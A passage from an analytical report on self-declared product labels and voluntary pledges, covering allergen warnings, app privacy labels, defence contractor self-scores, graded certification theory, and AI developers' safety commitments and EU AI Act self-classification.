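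The data support this only after some adjustment. In the unadjusted data, companies that did more internally also did more publicly, all the way up the scale. The decline appeared once the researchers adjusted for each company's external score in the previous year. Public activity then peaked in the sixth of ten groups ranked by internal action. A fitted curve instead turned down at an internal score of about 0.80 in the simpler versions and 0.45 in the most heavily adjusted one. The average company scored 0.41.

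Part of the decline may come from the scoring. The external score has only 24 questions, so a company that already answers yes to most of them can add few more. A company can also score lower without hiding anything it has done, because it never joined the Global Compact.

Companies with no recorded controversies had external scores about 0.026 lower than those with the worst record. This is the reverse of what Carlos and Lewis found, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore weak evidence that the best companies stay quiet, and it doesn't suggest that they doubt their own claims.

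### Whether the silent producers are safer

Under-claiming is common, but little of this evidence shows that safer producers are the ones that stay silent. The restaurants are the best example of that pattern, though they more likely stayed silent because of reputation than scruples. Hotel managers did express doubt, but the hotels that stayed silent tended to be worse than those that claimed the label.

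A label can be perverse, or a bad sign, only if some producers over-claim by using it without qualifying. Every labelled wine in Delmas and Grant's study came from certified grapes, so the 206 certified wines without the label couldn't make it a bad sign, however good they were.

The warning "may contain nuts", which is generally voluntary in the United States and the EU, works like a safety label in reverse, because shoppers may take its absence to mean that the food is safe. A cautious food maker may print the warning on food that contains no stray nuts, while a careless one may leave it off food that does. If enough makers made these two mistakes, food without the warning would be more dangerous than food with it. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to say that they can't rule out a danger.

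Ford, Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *Food allergen advisory labeling and product contamination with egg, milk, and peanut*, tested about 400 American supermarket foods. They found allergens in 5.3 percent of foods with a warning and 1.9 percent of similar foods without one. Most warnings were unnecessary for the packet tested, but someone with an allergy was still right to prefer food without a warning. The gap probably exists because makers mostly warn when there is a real risk, such as when the same factory handles peanuts. Fewer than two dozen of the foods were contaminated, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

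Unnecessary warnings can still do harm if shoppers stop believing them. In *Consumer attitudes and risks associated with packaged foods having advisory labeling regarding the presence of peanuts*, Hefle and colleagues (2007) surveyed people affected by food allergies. The share who heeded such warnings fell from 85 percent in 2003 to 75 percent in 2006. Yet when the researchers tested foods with a peanut warning, about one in ten contained peanut.

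## Yes-or-no labels against grades: the theory and the record

A yes-or-no label shows buyers only whether a product meets a threshold. If the pass mark is 50 out of 100, buyers can't tell a score of 51 from one of 99, or a score of 49 from one of 5. The label also gives producers no reason to improve a product that has already passed.

A producer that doesn't know whether it meets the threshold can't honestly claim the label. Suppose the standard is fewer than one failure in a hundred tests, and a developer has seen 5 failures in 500. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from 0.3 to 2.3 percent. If the developer leaves the box blank, buyers learn nothing about the 500 tests, but it could truthfully report the 5 failures and the range. A developer with 20 clean tests would have to report a range from 0 to 17 percent, so buyers would see how little it knew about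 its failure rate.

A scale with several levels also helps, because a producer with doubts can claim the highest level it is sure of and lose a level or two instead of the whole label.

A threshold can make some producers try harder, though. Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, shows that exact grades don't always motivate producers best, because a producer may stretch to reach a pass mark when it wouldn't stretch for a few more points. Suppose that reaching quality *q* costs a producer *q*²/2*a*, where *a* is its ability, and that buyers pay what they believe the quality to be worth. With exact grades, each producer chooses a quality equal to its ability. With only a pass mark of 60, the choices change:

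| Producer's ability | Quality with exact grades | Quality with a pass mark of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 70 | 70 | 60 |

The pass mark improves the two middle products, but the weakest producer gives up and the most able one does only enough to pass. Xiao finds that a pass-fail test raises average quality the most when most producers are near the top of the ability range. The best pass mark is then so high that even the most able producer must do more than it would under exact grades. An easy standard that most products already meet doesn't have this effect. When most producers have middling ability, setting a minimum and reporting exact quality above it works better.

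### When pass-fail tells the public more

Many certifiers measure quality exactly but publish only a pass. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that this can inform the public better than publishing exact grades, because more producers apply for certification.

In their model, each producer knows its own quality and decides whether to pay a fixed cost to apply. The certifier measures applicants' quality perfectly. The public then estimates each producer's quality, and that estimate is the producer's reward. The certifier wants the public's estimates to be as accurate as possible, as measured by the average squared gap between estimated and true quality (the remaining variance).

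Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and applying costs 40. With exact grades, a producer of quality 80 who applies gets 80 − 40 = 40. If everyone below 80 stays out, the public estimates the quality of ungraded producers at 40, so this producer gets 40 either way. Only producers above 80 apply, and the remaining variance in quality is about 427.

If the certifier reports only whether a producer is above 50, the public estimates quality at 75 for those that pass and 25 for the rest. Passing is worth 50, more than the cost of 40, so every producer above 50 applies. A producer of quality 55 wouldn't pay 40 to be known as a 55, but it will pay 40 to be taken for a 75. The remaining variance falls to about 208.

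If applying costs 10, every producer above 20 applies for an exact grade, and the remaining variance is only about 7. Exact grades leave less variance than this pass mark whenever applying costs less than about 31.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider "honours" grading, which gives middling producers a plain pass and the best producers exact grades. When applying costs 40, the certifier can set the pass mark at 40 and publish exact grades above 80. When it costs 10, the certifier can set the pass mark at 10 and publish exact grades above 20.

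| Scheme | Remaining variance if applying costs 40 | Remaining variance if applying costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | 833 | 833 |
| Exact grades | 427 | 7 |
| Pass mark of 50 | 208 | 208 |
| Honours | 107 | 2 |

The paper's general result is that whenever applying costs something, exact grades are never the best scheme, and the best is always either pass-fail or honours. Pass-fail is best in some markets, such as those where low quality is common and applying is expensive. But several letter grades can be best if the public already expects more of some producers than of others. A builder with a poor reputation might pay for a silver rating that would be worthless to a respected builder.

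If certifiers use coarse grades to attract applicants, compulsory labels shouldn't need them. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries, and only 5 had exact grades or more than a few levels. All five compulsory labels had fine or exact grades. Five compulsory labels is a small sample, and voluntary schemes might prefer labels that are easy to read. But when the US Federal Trade Commission considered replacing the energy costs on its compulsory appliance label with stars, it found in tests that consumers learned most from the exact figures.

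This defence of pass-fail is weak for a self-declared label. In the model, coarse grades help because applying is expensive, but ticking a box usually isn't. The model also relies on a certifier that measures quality truthfully. If nobody checks and producers lose nothing by lying, their claims are uninformative, and the remaining variance is 833 whether they tick a box or give themselves a score. The claims remain partly informative if producers do lose something by lying, as in Kartik's model.

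### Tiers and the fear of rejection

Producers in *Coarse Grades* are never rejected, because they know their own quality and apply only if they will pass. A producer that is unsure has to consider how a rejection would look. Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), who study such producers and show that it can matter whether the public learns of failed applications.

Suppose buyers value a product at 90 if it has a demanding label, 50 if it has no label, and 30 if they know it failed. A producer with a 30 percent chance of passing can expect 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 30 = 48 by applying, which is less than the 50 it gets without a label, so it doesn't apply. If the certifier keeps rejections secret, the producer can expect 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62, so it applies. If it can also fall back on an easier label worth 60, it can expect 69.

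A second, easier label therefore gives an unsure producer a reason to try for the harder one. But some products with the easier label will have failed to earn the harder one, and buyers who know this will value the easier label less than they otherwise would.

No examiner can reject a self-declared label, so a producer unsure whether its product qualifies risks later exposure rather than rejection. A lower tier reduces that risk by letting the producer make a more modest claim.

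### What a middle grade would do to a perverse label

The earlier example of two hundred developers shows how much a lower level could help. With a yes-or-no label, 58 percent of labelled systems met the standard, compared with 64 percent of unlabelled ones. Suppose there is also a lower level that means "probably meets the standard, but we aren't certain", and the scrupulous developers claim it for all 40 systems that meet the standard but had no label, and for 10 of the 19 that fail. The careless developers still claim the top level.

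| Claim | Systems | Share that meet the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | 131 | 58% |
| Lower level | 50 | 80% |
| No claim | 19 | 21% |

A label at either level is now a good sign, since 64 percent of the systems that have one meet the standard. Scrupulous developers who used to stay silent now claim the lower level. But other developers still claim the top level falsely, which makes it a worse sign than the lower one, so a buyer who trusted the order of the levels would choose badly. Fixing that requires making the top level hard to claim falsely.

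### Privacy labels on a million apps

Google's app store has the largest collection of detailed self-declared labels that researchers have studied. Since July 2022, Google has required developers to complete a data safety form covering 14 categories of data, such as location and contacts. Developers must state whether the app collects or shares each category and why. Google reviews the forms, but developers supply the answers. This is a graded label because it covers each point separately.

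An app's label over-claims privacy if it omits data that the app collects, and under-claims it if it lists data that the app doesn't collect. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues found signs of both in *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, a study of 1.1 million apps with at least 1,000 downloads. Only about half of the apps had a label in May 2023, ten months after Google's deadline. *KeyDroid* (2025) reports that the share has since risen but is still well below the 100% that Google requires.

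Khandelwal and colleagues couldn't see what data each app sent, so they looked for code that contradicted the developers' claims. Of the 15,000 most popular apps whose developers said they shared no data, 42 percent contained another company's advertising or analytics code, which usually sends data to that company. This is strong evidence of over-claiming but not proof in each case, since an app can contain code that it doesn't use.

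To look for under-claiming, they counted apps whose developers had ticked almost everything, and found about 3,500 that listed at least six of the seven possible purposes for every type of data they collected. They also found that 11.5 percent of apps were labeled as collecting or sharing precise location, although these apps lacked permission to read it. Some developers had plainly misunderstood the form, since about 40 percent of apps were labeled as neither collecting nor sharing data but encrypting it in transit.

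Developers' emails explain some of the under-claiming. Khandelwal and colleagues received 889 usable replies and analysed 225 of them. Some developers had noticed that Google looks for undeclared data collection but not for declarations of data they don't collect. One wrote that "it is safe to declare all possible data". Others had submitted whatever form Google would accept.

This is good evidence that producers under-claim when only over-claiming is risky. But not all of these developers were scrupulous. Someone who ticks every box without looking at the app is careless, even though the result is an under-claim. Careless producers may give whichever answer causes the least trouble. On Google's form that is sometimes "yes, we collect it", but on a safety tick-box it is probably "yes, it's safe".

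More recent studies compare the labels with other evidence, and each comparison has a different weakness. Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues, in *Disclosure Divergence*, used a language model to read the privacy policies of 6,051 apps in 2025 and compared them with the labels, category by category. The two disagreed about a third of the time:

| | Policy mentions it, label doesn't | Label mentions it, policy doesn't |
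|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 23.7% | 9.5% |
| Sharing data | 26.0% | 5.0% |

If the policies are accurate, over-claiming is two to five times as common as under-claiming. But Khatun and colleagues warn that a mismatch doesn't prove the label false. Lawyers may write a policy to cover data that the app might collect one day. Google also lets developers leave out data they send to a "service provider" that processes it only on their behalf, so a developer can send data to a large analytics company and truthfully declare that it shares nothing. When a company wrote only that it "may share" information, the researchers counted every category its app collected as shared, which could exaggerate the omissions.

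The labels were still somewhat informative. Khatun and colleagues measured agreement between the labels and the apps' policies on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.31 for collecting data and 0.16 for sharing it. A score above zero means that apps were more likely to declare a category if their policies mentioned it. If the policies are accurate, the labels therefore pass the information test, though only weakly for sharing.

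In *PrivPRISM*, Silva, Denipitiyage and Mahanti (2026) found that the labels of mobile games disclosed only 36.4 percent of the sensitive data that the games' code could access, while their privacy policies disclosed 66.8 percent. But an app that can access data doesn't necessarily collect it. *KeyDroid* notes that under Google's rules, data counts as collected only if it leaves the phone.

The same problem affects *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden, 2024). They compared the labels of 20 apps with the apps' code, permissions and input screens, and concluded that the messaging app Signal under-reported the data it collected and Instagram over-reported it. But they counted anything an app took in from the user or the phone as collected, whether or not the app sent it anywhere. An app that keeps most of its data on the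 phone would therefore seem to under-report. A shopper who took the finding as evidence that Signal is less honest than Instagram could easily be wrong.

Many of the errors seem to come from developers who don't know the answers. *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig, 2026) surveyed 41 developers and examined 172 online discussions involving 642 more. In 65 of the discussions, the main problem was working out what other companies' code collects. Developers in the survey were fairly confident they knew what data their own apps handled, but less sure how to enter it on the form. Fifteen of the 41 didn't sort their data into Google's categories, in some cases because they believed their apps collected no data. One developer avoided the work by collecting as little data as possible, which improves privacy whether or not the label is accurate.

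A detailed form gives a developer more chances to tell the truth than a single tick-box, but it also contains more questions that the developer can't answer. A developer that doesn't know what its advertising code sends will get the entry wrong however many boxes there are, unless the form includes a "don't know" option.

### Defence contractors' scores for themselves

The US Department of Defense has asked contractors for both a yes-or-no claim and a score. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information are supposed to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such as controlling who can log in. The department long relied on contractors' own statements that they met the requirements, and government assessors checked only some of those statements, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification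 (CMMC) Program* (2024).

The Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) introduced a rule for scoring contractors. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it hasn't met, more for the important ones, so a score can fall as low as −203. The rule also grades how much confidence each score deserves. Contractors do "Basic" assessments themselves, while government assessors do "Medium" and "High" ones, so an official can see both the score and who assessed it.

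Contractors have admitted to large gaps. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports that in surveys by Merrill Research for the security company CyberSheath, the average self-reported score was positive for the first time in 2025, at 33, and reached 51 in 2026. Full compliance requires 110. A yes-or-no claim would have hidden the size of these gaps. The contractors' earlier claims weren't necessarily lies, since they could often treat a written plan to close a gap as enough. But the scores are the best sign in this record that producers will report faults on a scale even when they wouldn't volunteer them on a yes-or-no form.

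The accuracy of the scores is harder to judge. A 2019 audit by the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently using required protections such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in). The audit supports the case for outside checks, but it predates the scores, so it can't show how much contractors inflate them. Measuring that would require the contractor's score and the government's score for the same company at the same time.

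Contractors' own confidence is a poor substitute. In a survey by Kiteworks, another security company, 96 percent were confident that their scores would survive a review, but only 60 percent reported having a current score on file, according to MeriTalk. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* reports that even among the firms with the weakest compliance, 80 percent were confident. In Merrill's survey, confidence in the scores' accuracy had dropped sharply as the scores rose. The two surveys may have asked different questions of different firms, and both sponsors sell security products or services, so they benefit from bad news about contractors' readiness.

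Outside assessments give a rough idea of how often contractors' confidence is misplaced. MeriTalk describes a survey in which 63 percent of contractors that had been assessed said they passed on the first attempt. Nearly all of those assessed had hired advisers to prepare, and firms that volunteer early are probably among the best prepared. The first-time failure rate among all contractors could therefore be considerably higher than the 37 percent implied by the survey.

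The department had planned to require outside assessments for many contractors from 10 November 2026, under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Alspach's *CMMC* (2026) reports that in July the department suspended the requirement and began a 60-day review, but kept the self-assessments. Officials feared that the cost would drive small firms out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), which cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. GAO had also found that the department relied on private assessors without systematically examining outside factors that could disrupt the plan. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

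In the meantime the main deterrent is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that makes false claims for payment. The act covers reckless claims as well as deliberate lies, so it can apply to a contractor that never checked its score. In the Kiteworks survey, 84 percent of contractors worried about this risk and 92 percent had already involved lawyers or compliance staff. Contractors seem to take the threat seriously, but the confidence of the weakest firms suggests that some still don't check properly.

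### Stars that need a test, and stars that companies leave off

Singapore's label for smart devices avoids self-declaration at the top of the scale. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore launched the scheme in 2020 for products such as home routers and cameras, with four levels:

| Level | What the device must have | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections, such as no shared default password and a supply of updates | Developer's declaration |
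| 2 | Security built in throughout design and development | Developer's declaration |
| 3 | No common flaws in its software | Laboratory analysis |
| 4 | Resistance to common attacks | Laboratory attack tests |

A careless developer can over-claim at the first two levels, but it can't reach the third without laboratory tests. The top level in the example of the two hundred developers had no such protection. A small company that can't afford the tests can still truthfully claim a lower level.

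A device with four stars has met stricter requirements than a device with two, but it has also undergone more checks. A two-star camera might be as secure as a four-star one whose maker paid for the tests. As with environmental product declarations, comparing the levels can't separate the effect of the grades from that of the outside checks. Researchers could learn more by sending a random sample of Level 1 and Level 2 devices to the same laboratories.

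Australia's Health Star Rating, introduced in 2014 for packaged food, has a different weakness. It is voluntary, so a company can leave the stars off a product that scores poorly. Companies calculate their own ratings, from half a star to five, with a public formula that raises the rating for fibre and protein and lowers it for sugar, salt and saturated fat. Much of the information the formula uses is already on the packet, so a false rating is fairly easy to catch.

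Many companies seem to have left the stars off products that would have scored poorly. *Uptake of Australia's Health Star Rating System* (Jones, Shahid and Neal, 2018) found stars on little more than a quarter of eligible products in 2017, and about three-quarters of the products with stars had at least three. By late 2023, only about a third of eligible products had stars, although governments had set a target of half.

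Low scores can't explain all of the missing stars, since many healthy products went without them too. Still, the pattern fits the prediction in *Coarse Grades* that exact grades attract mainly the best producers when joining is voluntary. These companies' silence is the opposite of the scrupulous developer's, because they can work out their ratings and those with the worst scores have the strongest reason to say nothing. A shopper should therefore take missing stars as a mildly bad sign. If the stars were compulsory, shoppers wouldn't have to guess, and companies with poor scores could no longer hide among those that had never bothered to use them.

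## AI developers' pledges and self-classification

An AI developer makes a yes-or-no claim when it signs a public pledge or decides that a law doesn't cover one of its systems. A pledge is a promise about future conduct, so a developer over-claims if it signs one and doesn't keep it. It also over-claims if it treats a system as outside a law that in fact covers the system.

### Promises to the White House

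In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their own models (red-teaming) and to share information about risks. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to monitor them.

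Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13 percent (4 points). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent in one place, but only 17 percent fits the scores it reports for individual companies. Adding up 30 yes-or-no answers gave each company a graded score, which showed differences between companies that looked identical on the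 list of signatories.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights very well and reasonably say nothing about it, since the details might help a thief. But secrecy probably doesn't explain all the zeros, because at least one company had published enough to earn the point for each of the three indicators on model weights.

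Some scores may also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though message encryption on its platforms hides child sexual exploitation from investigators. Companies could also earn points for promises that barely applied to them. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either.

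Vague wording made the scoring harder. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 percent. That is only moderately good, because about half of the answers were "yes", so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. If researchers with written criteria disagree on about a quarter of the answers, a company can easily persuade itself that it has kept its pledges.

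Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the pledge, so their study can't settle whether the pledge passes the information test. If the standard is a score of at least 60 percent, six of the 16 signatories (37.5 percent) met it. Signing would then be a good sign if a smaller share of similar companies that didn't sign would meet the standard, and a bad sign if a larger share would.

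The order in which companies signed gives a hint, though.

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

The July 2023 group did not score lowest, so the worst companies were probably not the keenest to sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that its members' practices already fitted the commitments better than later signers' did. Differences in time are a less likely explanation for the gap between the two 2023 groups, since both had more than 15 months to publish evidence, while Apple had only about five.

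A company's size and line of business may matter more than when it signed. Six of the seven earliest signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, and they averaged 74 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September group's average. Large developers have more staff to write reports, and the commitments suit them better. Several of the September signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them. The White House may also have approached the leading developers first.

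The pattern is still evidence that the worst developers didn't join first, but the membership could get worse later. TRUSTe's privacy seal also began with trustworthy companies, and its membership became less trustworthy as others joined.

### The promise to publish a safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. This promise is easier to check than most of the White House commitments, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

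The deadline was February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept the promise. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six hadn't: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

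Those six companies are the clearest case of over-claiming among the AI pledges, but they may not all have been careless or dishonest. Some may have stopped building models advanced enough to need a framework. Mistral may have an unpublished one. It has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires developers of the most advanced models to give a framework to the EU's AI Office.

A rough version of the information test is possible here. All 12 companies with a published framework had signed the pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed it nor published a framework. If the standard is simply having a public framework, no company under-claimed, so the pledge couldn't be perverse by that measure.

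That result follows partly from the pledge itself, since the signatories had promised to publish a framework. But several of the companies that signed had begun publishing frameworks in 2023, before anyone asked them to sign.

Publishing a framework is a low standard, however, because a framework can be vague. Stelling and colleagues, who mostly work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 54 percent.

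The signatories had agreed in Seoul to say at what point a risk would become intolerable, but all 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. On major decisions such as whether to pause development, most wrote that they "may consider" an action or would take it "as appropriate". Such promises are almost impossible to break, so outsiders can't count violations.

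These low scores don't show that companies broke their promises, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard well above what the companies had agreed to at Seoul. They also scored only what the frameworks contain, so a careful company with a thin document would score lower than a careless one with a detailed document. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that some signatories have since departed from their published frameworks or weakened them.

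### Who signed the EU's code of practice

In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to a developer whether it signs or not. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, while other developers must prove it in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that already does what the code requires therefore has good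 reasons to sign rather than stay silent.

Some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, were among the first to sign the code, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. The page gives no reason for the shorter list. A company may have withdrawn, merged or stopped making models, and a reader of the current list alone wouldn't know it had ever signed.

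Meta refused to sign the EU code, saying that it restricts innovation and that Europe was going in the wrong direction. Elon Musk's company xAI supported the part on safety but called the other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an over-reach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Neither company said it was unsure whether it could follow the rules, which is what a scrupulous developer would worry about.

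Letting companies sign chapters separately made the code slightly more like a graded label. If the only choice had been to sign all of it or none, xAI would have had to accept rules it disliked or refuse, as Meta did.

The table compares the companies that have published frameworks. The framework scores come from Stelling and colleagues, and the White House scores come from Wang and colleagues.

| Company | EU code | Framework score | White House score |
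|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Signed | 33% | 83% |
| G42 | Not signed | 24% | Not a signatory |
| Meta | Refused | 21% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Microsoft | Signed | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | Signed | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 16% | Not a signatory |
| NVIDIA | Not signed | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | Not signed | 11% | Not a signatory |
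| Naver | Not signed | 10% | Not a signatory |
| Cohere | Signed | 8% | 43% |

The six companies that signed the whole code have an average framework score of 22 percent, compared with 16 percent for the five that signed none of it. Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole gap, since the other four signatories average 16 percent. Of the 30 possible pairs of one signatory and one non-signatory, the signatory has the higher score in 19, which could easily happen by chance with so few companies. A signature is therefore at best a weak sign of a better framework, and there is no evidence here that it is a sign of a worse one.

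The same scores are a weak test of the White House pledge. The eight companies in the table that signed it average 21 percent, compared with 15 percent for the four that didn't. The White House may never have approached those four, which include G42 from Abu Dhabi and Naver from South Korea.

Meta is the best candidate for a good developer without the label, since its framework scored higher than those of four companies that signed the whole code. Stelling and colleagues reward explicit commitments, and Meta's framework is more explicit than Google DeepMind's about how harm could occur and how Meta will monitor models after release. Other outside scorecards rank Meta well below Google DeepMind because they also count things such as safety research and published test results. Whether Meta is a better developer than the signatories depends on which matters more, explicit commitments or the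 other things those scorecards count.

The opposite case is xAI, which signed the safety chapter although its framework scored 5 percent on measures to reduce risk, the lowest of the 12. This mismatch doesn't prove over-claiming, because the code is a promise to the AI Office about future conduct and the framework dates from 2025. Finding out whether xAI over-claimed would require comparing its conduct with the chapter it signed.

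These comparisons leave out the companies that might matter most, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Both make widely used models, but neither has a framework to score or appears on the list of the code's signatories. If their safety work turned out to be better than that of most signatories, the pledges would look much worse as a guide to safety.

### Deciding that a system isn't high-risk

A provider whose system falls in one of the AI Act's listed areas, such as hiring or credit scoring, can still declare it not high-risk. Besides posing no significant risk, the system must meet at least one of four conditions, which Paul, Weiss (2026), a law firm, summarises:

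- It performs only a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A program that converts job applications into a standard format could probably qualify for the exemption. One that predicts each applicant's performance from personal data couldn't, because that is profiling, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the exemption is narrow, and a provider has to judge an AI agent as a whole, so it can't exempt the agent on the grounds that each part does only a small task.

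Authorities can demand to see the provider's written assessment, which must be ready before the system goes on the market. Because the provider must also register the system in an EU database, the public can see more than it could if exempt providers simply kept quiet:

| Provider's judgement | What it must do | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| In a listed area and high-risk | Meet the full requirements and register | An entry for a high-risk system, in most areas |
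| In a listed area but exempt | Document its assessment and register | An entry for an exempt system, in most areas |
| Outside the listed areas | Nothing under these rules | Nothing |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed ending the registration requirement for exempt systems. The public would then have been unable to tell them apart from systems outside the listed areas. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and the Council and Parliament kept the requirement.

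However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deletes two items that the original Act required providers of exempt systems to register: a short summary of their grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and a list of the EU countries where it was available. Providers must still state which of the four conditions they rely on. The public will therefore see a provider's conclusion but not its reasons, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

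The shorter form will save providers little work, because they still have to write the assessment. It removes an easy way for outsiders to notice a bad one. A researcher reading a few hundred summaries might have found that many providers had copied the same paragraph, or had described a system that obviously influences decisions as "preparatory". Careful providers also lose a chance to show that they have thought about the question.

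Providers will be tempted to claim exemptions they don't qualify for, because an exemption saves them the cost of meeting the full requirements. The Act provides for fines if a provider misclassified a system to avoid those requirements. A provider that made an honest or careless mistake must correct it, and risks a fine if it doesn't. The fines therefore deter deliberate misclassification more than carelessness.

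Providers can also under-claim the exemption. A cautious provider may put a simple scheduling tool through the full high-risk procedure because it isn't sure the exemption applies. A buyer comparing that tool with a competitor's exempt one would see "high-risk" beside the more careful company's name and might well choose the competitor's tool.

Nobody can yet measure how often either mistake happens, because the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for systems in the listed areas to December 2027. Once the rules apply, authorities could draw a random sample of exempt systems from the database and check each provider's assessment. They would also need to look for systems wrongly missing from the database.

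### Silent employers in New York

New York City has a similar rule for hiring software, Local Law 144, but employers that consider themselves exempt don't have to register anything. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must then publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

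The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they do any of these.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

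Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so the lack of a published audit from more than 95 percent of them doesn't show that they broke it. If the law covered 20 employers, including all 18 that published an audit, 90 percent complied with the duty to publish, compared with only 9 percent if it covered 200. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may use one but let recruiters make the decision, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which of these is true.

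An audit reports an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. This may be because the tools are fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest it may also be because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer with a bad result could conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool and leave the audit unpublished.

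If that happens often, silence is a bad sign, as it was for foods without health stars. The employers that publish would be those with good results or a strict reading of the law. This reverses the story of the two developers, in which the careful one stays silent. In New York, a careless employer can claim to be exempt without doing anything.

A later audit suggests that some silent employers were probably breaking the law. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They couldn't be sure of these, because a company's website doesn't show how much weight its recruiters give to a score.

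### Over-claiming, but no sign of a perverse label

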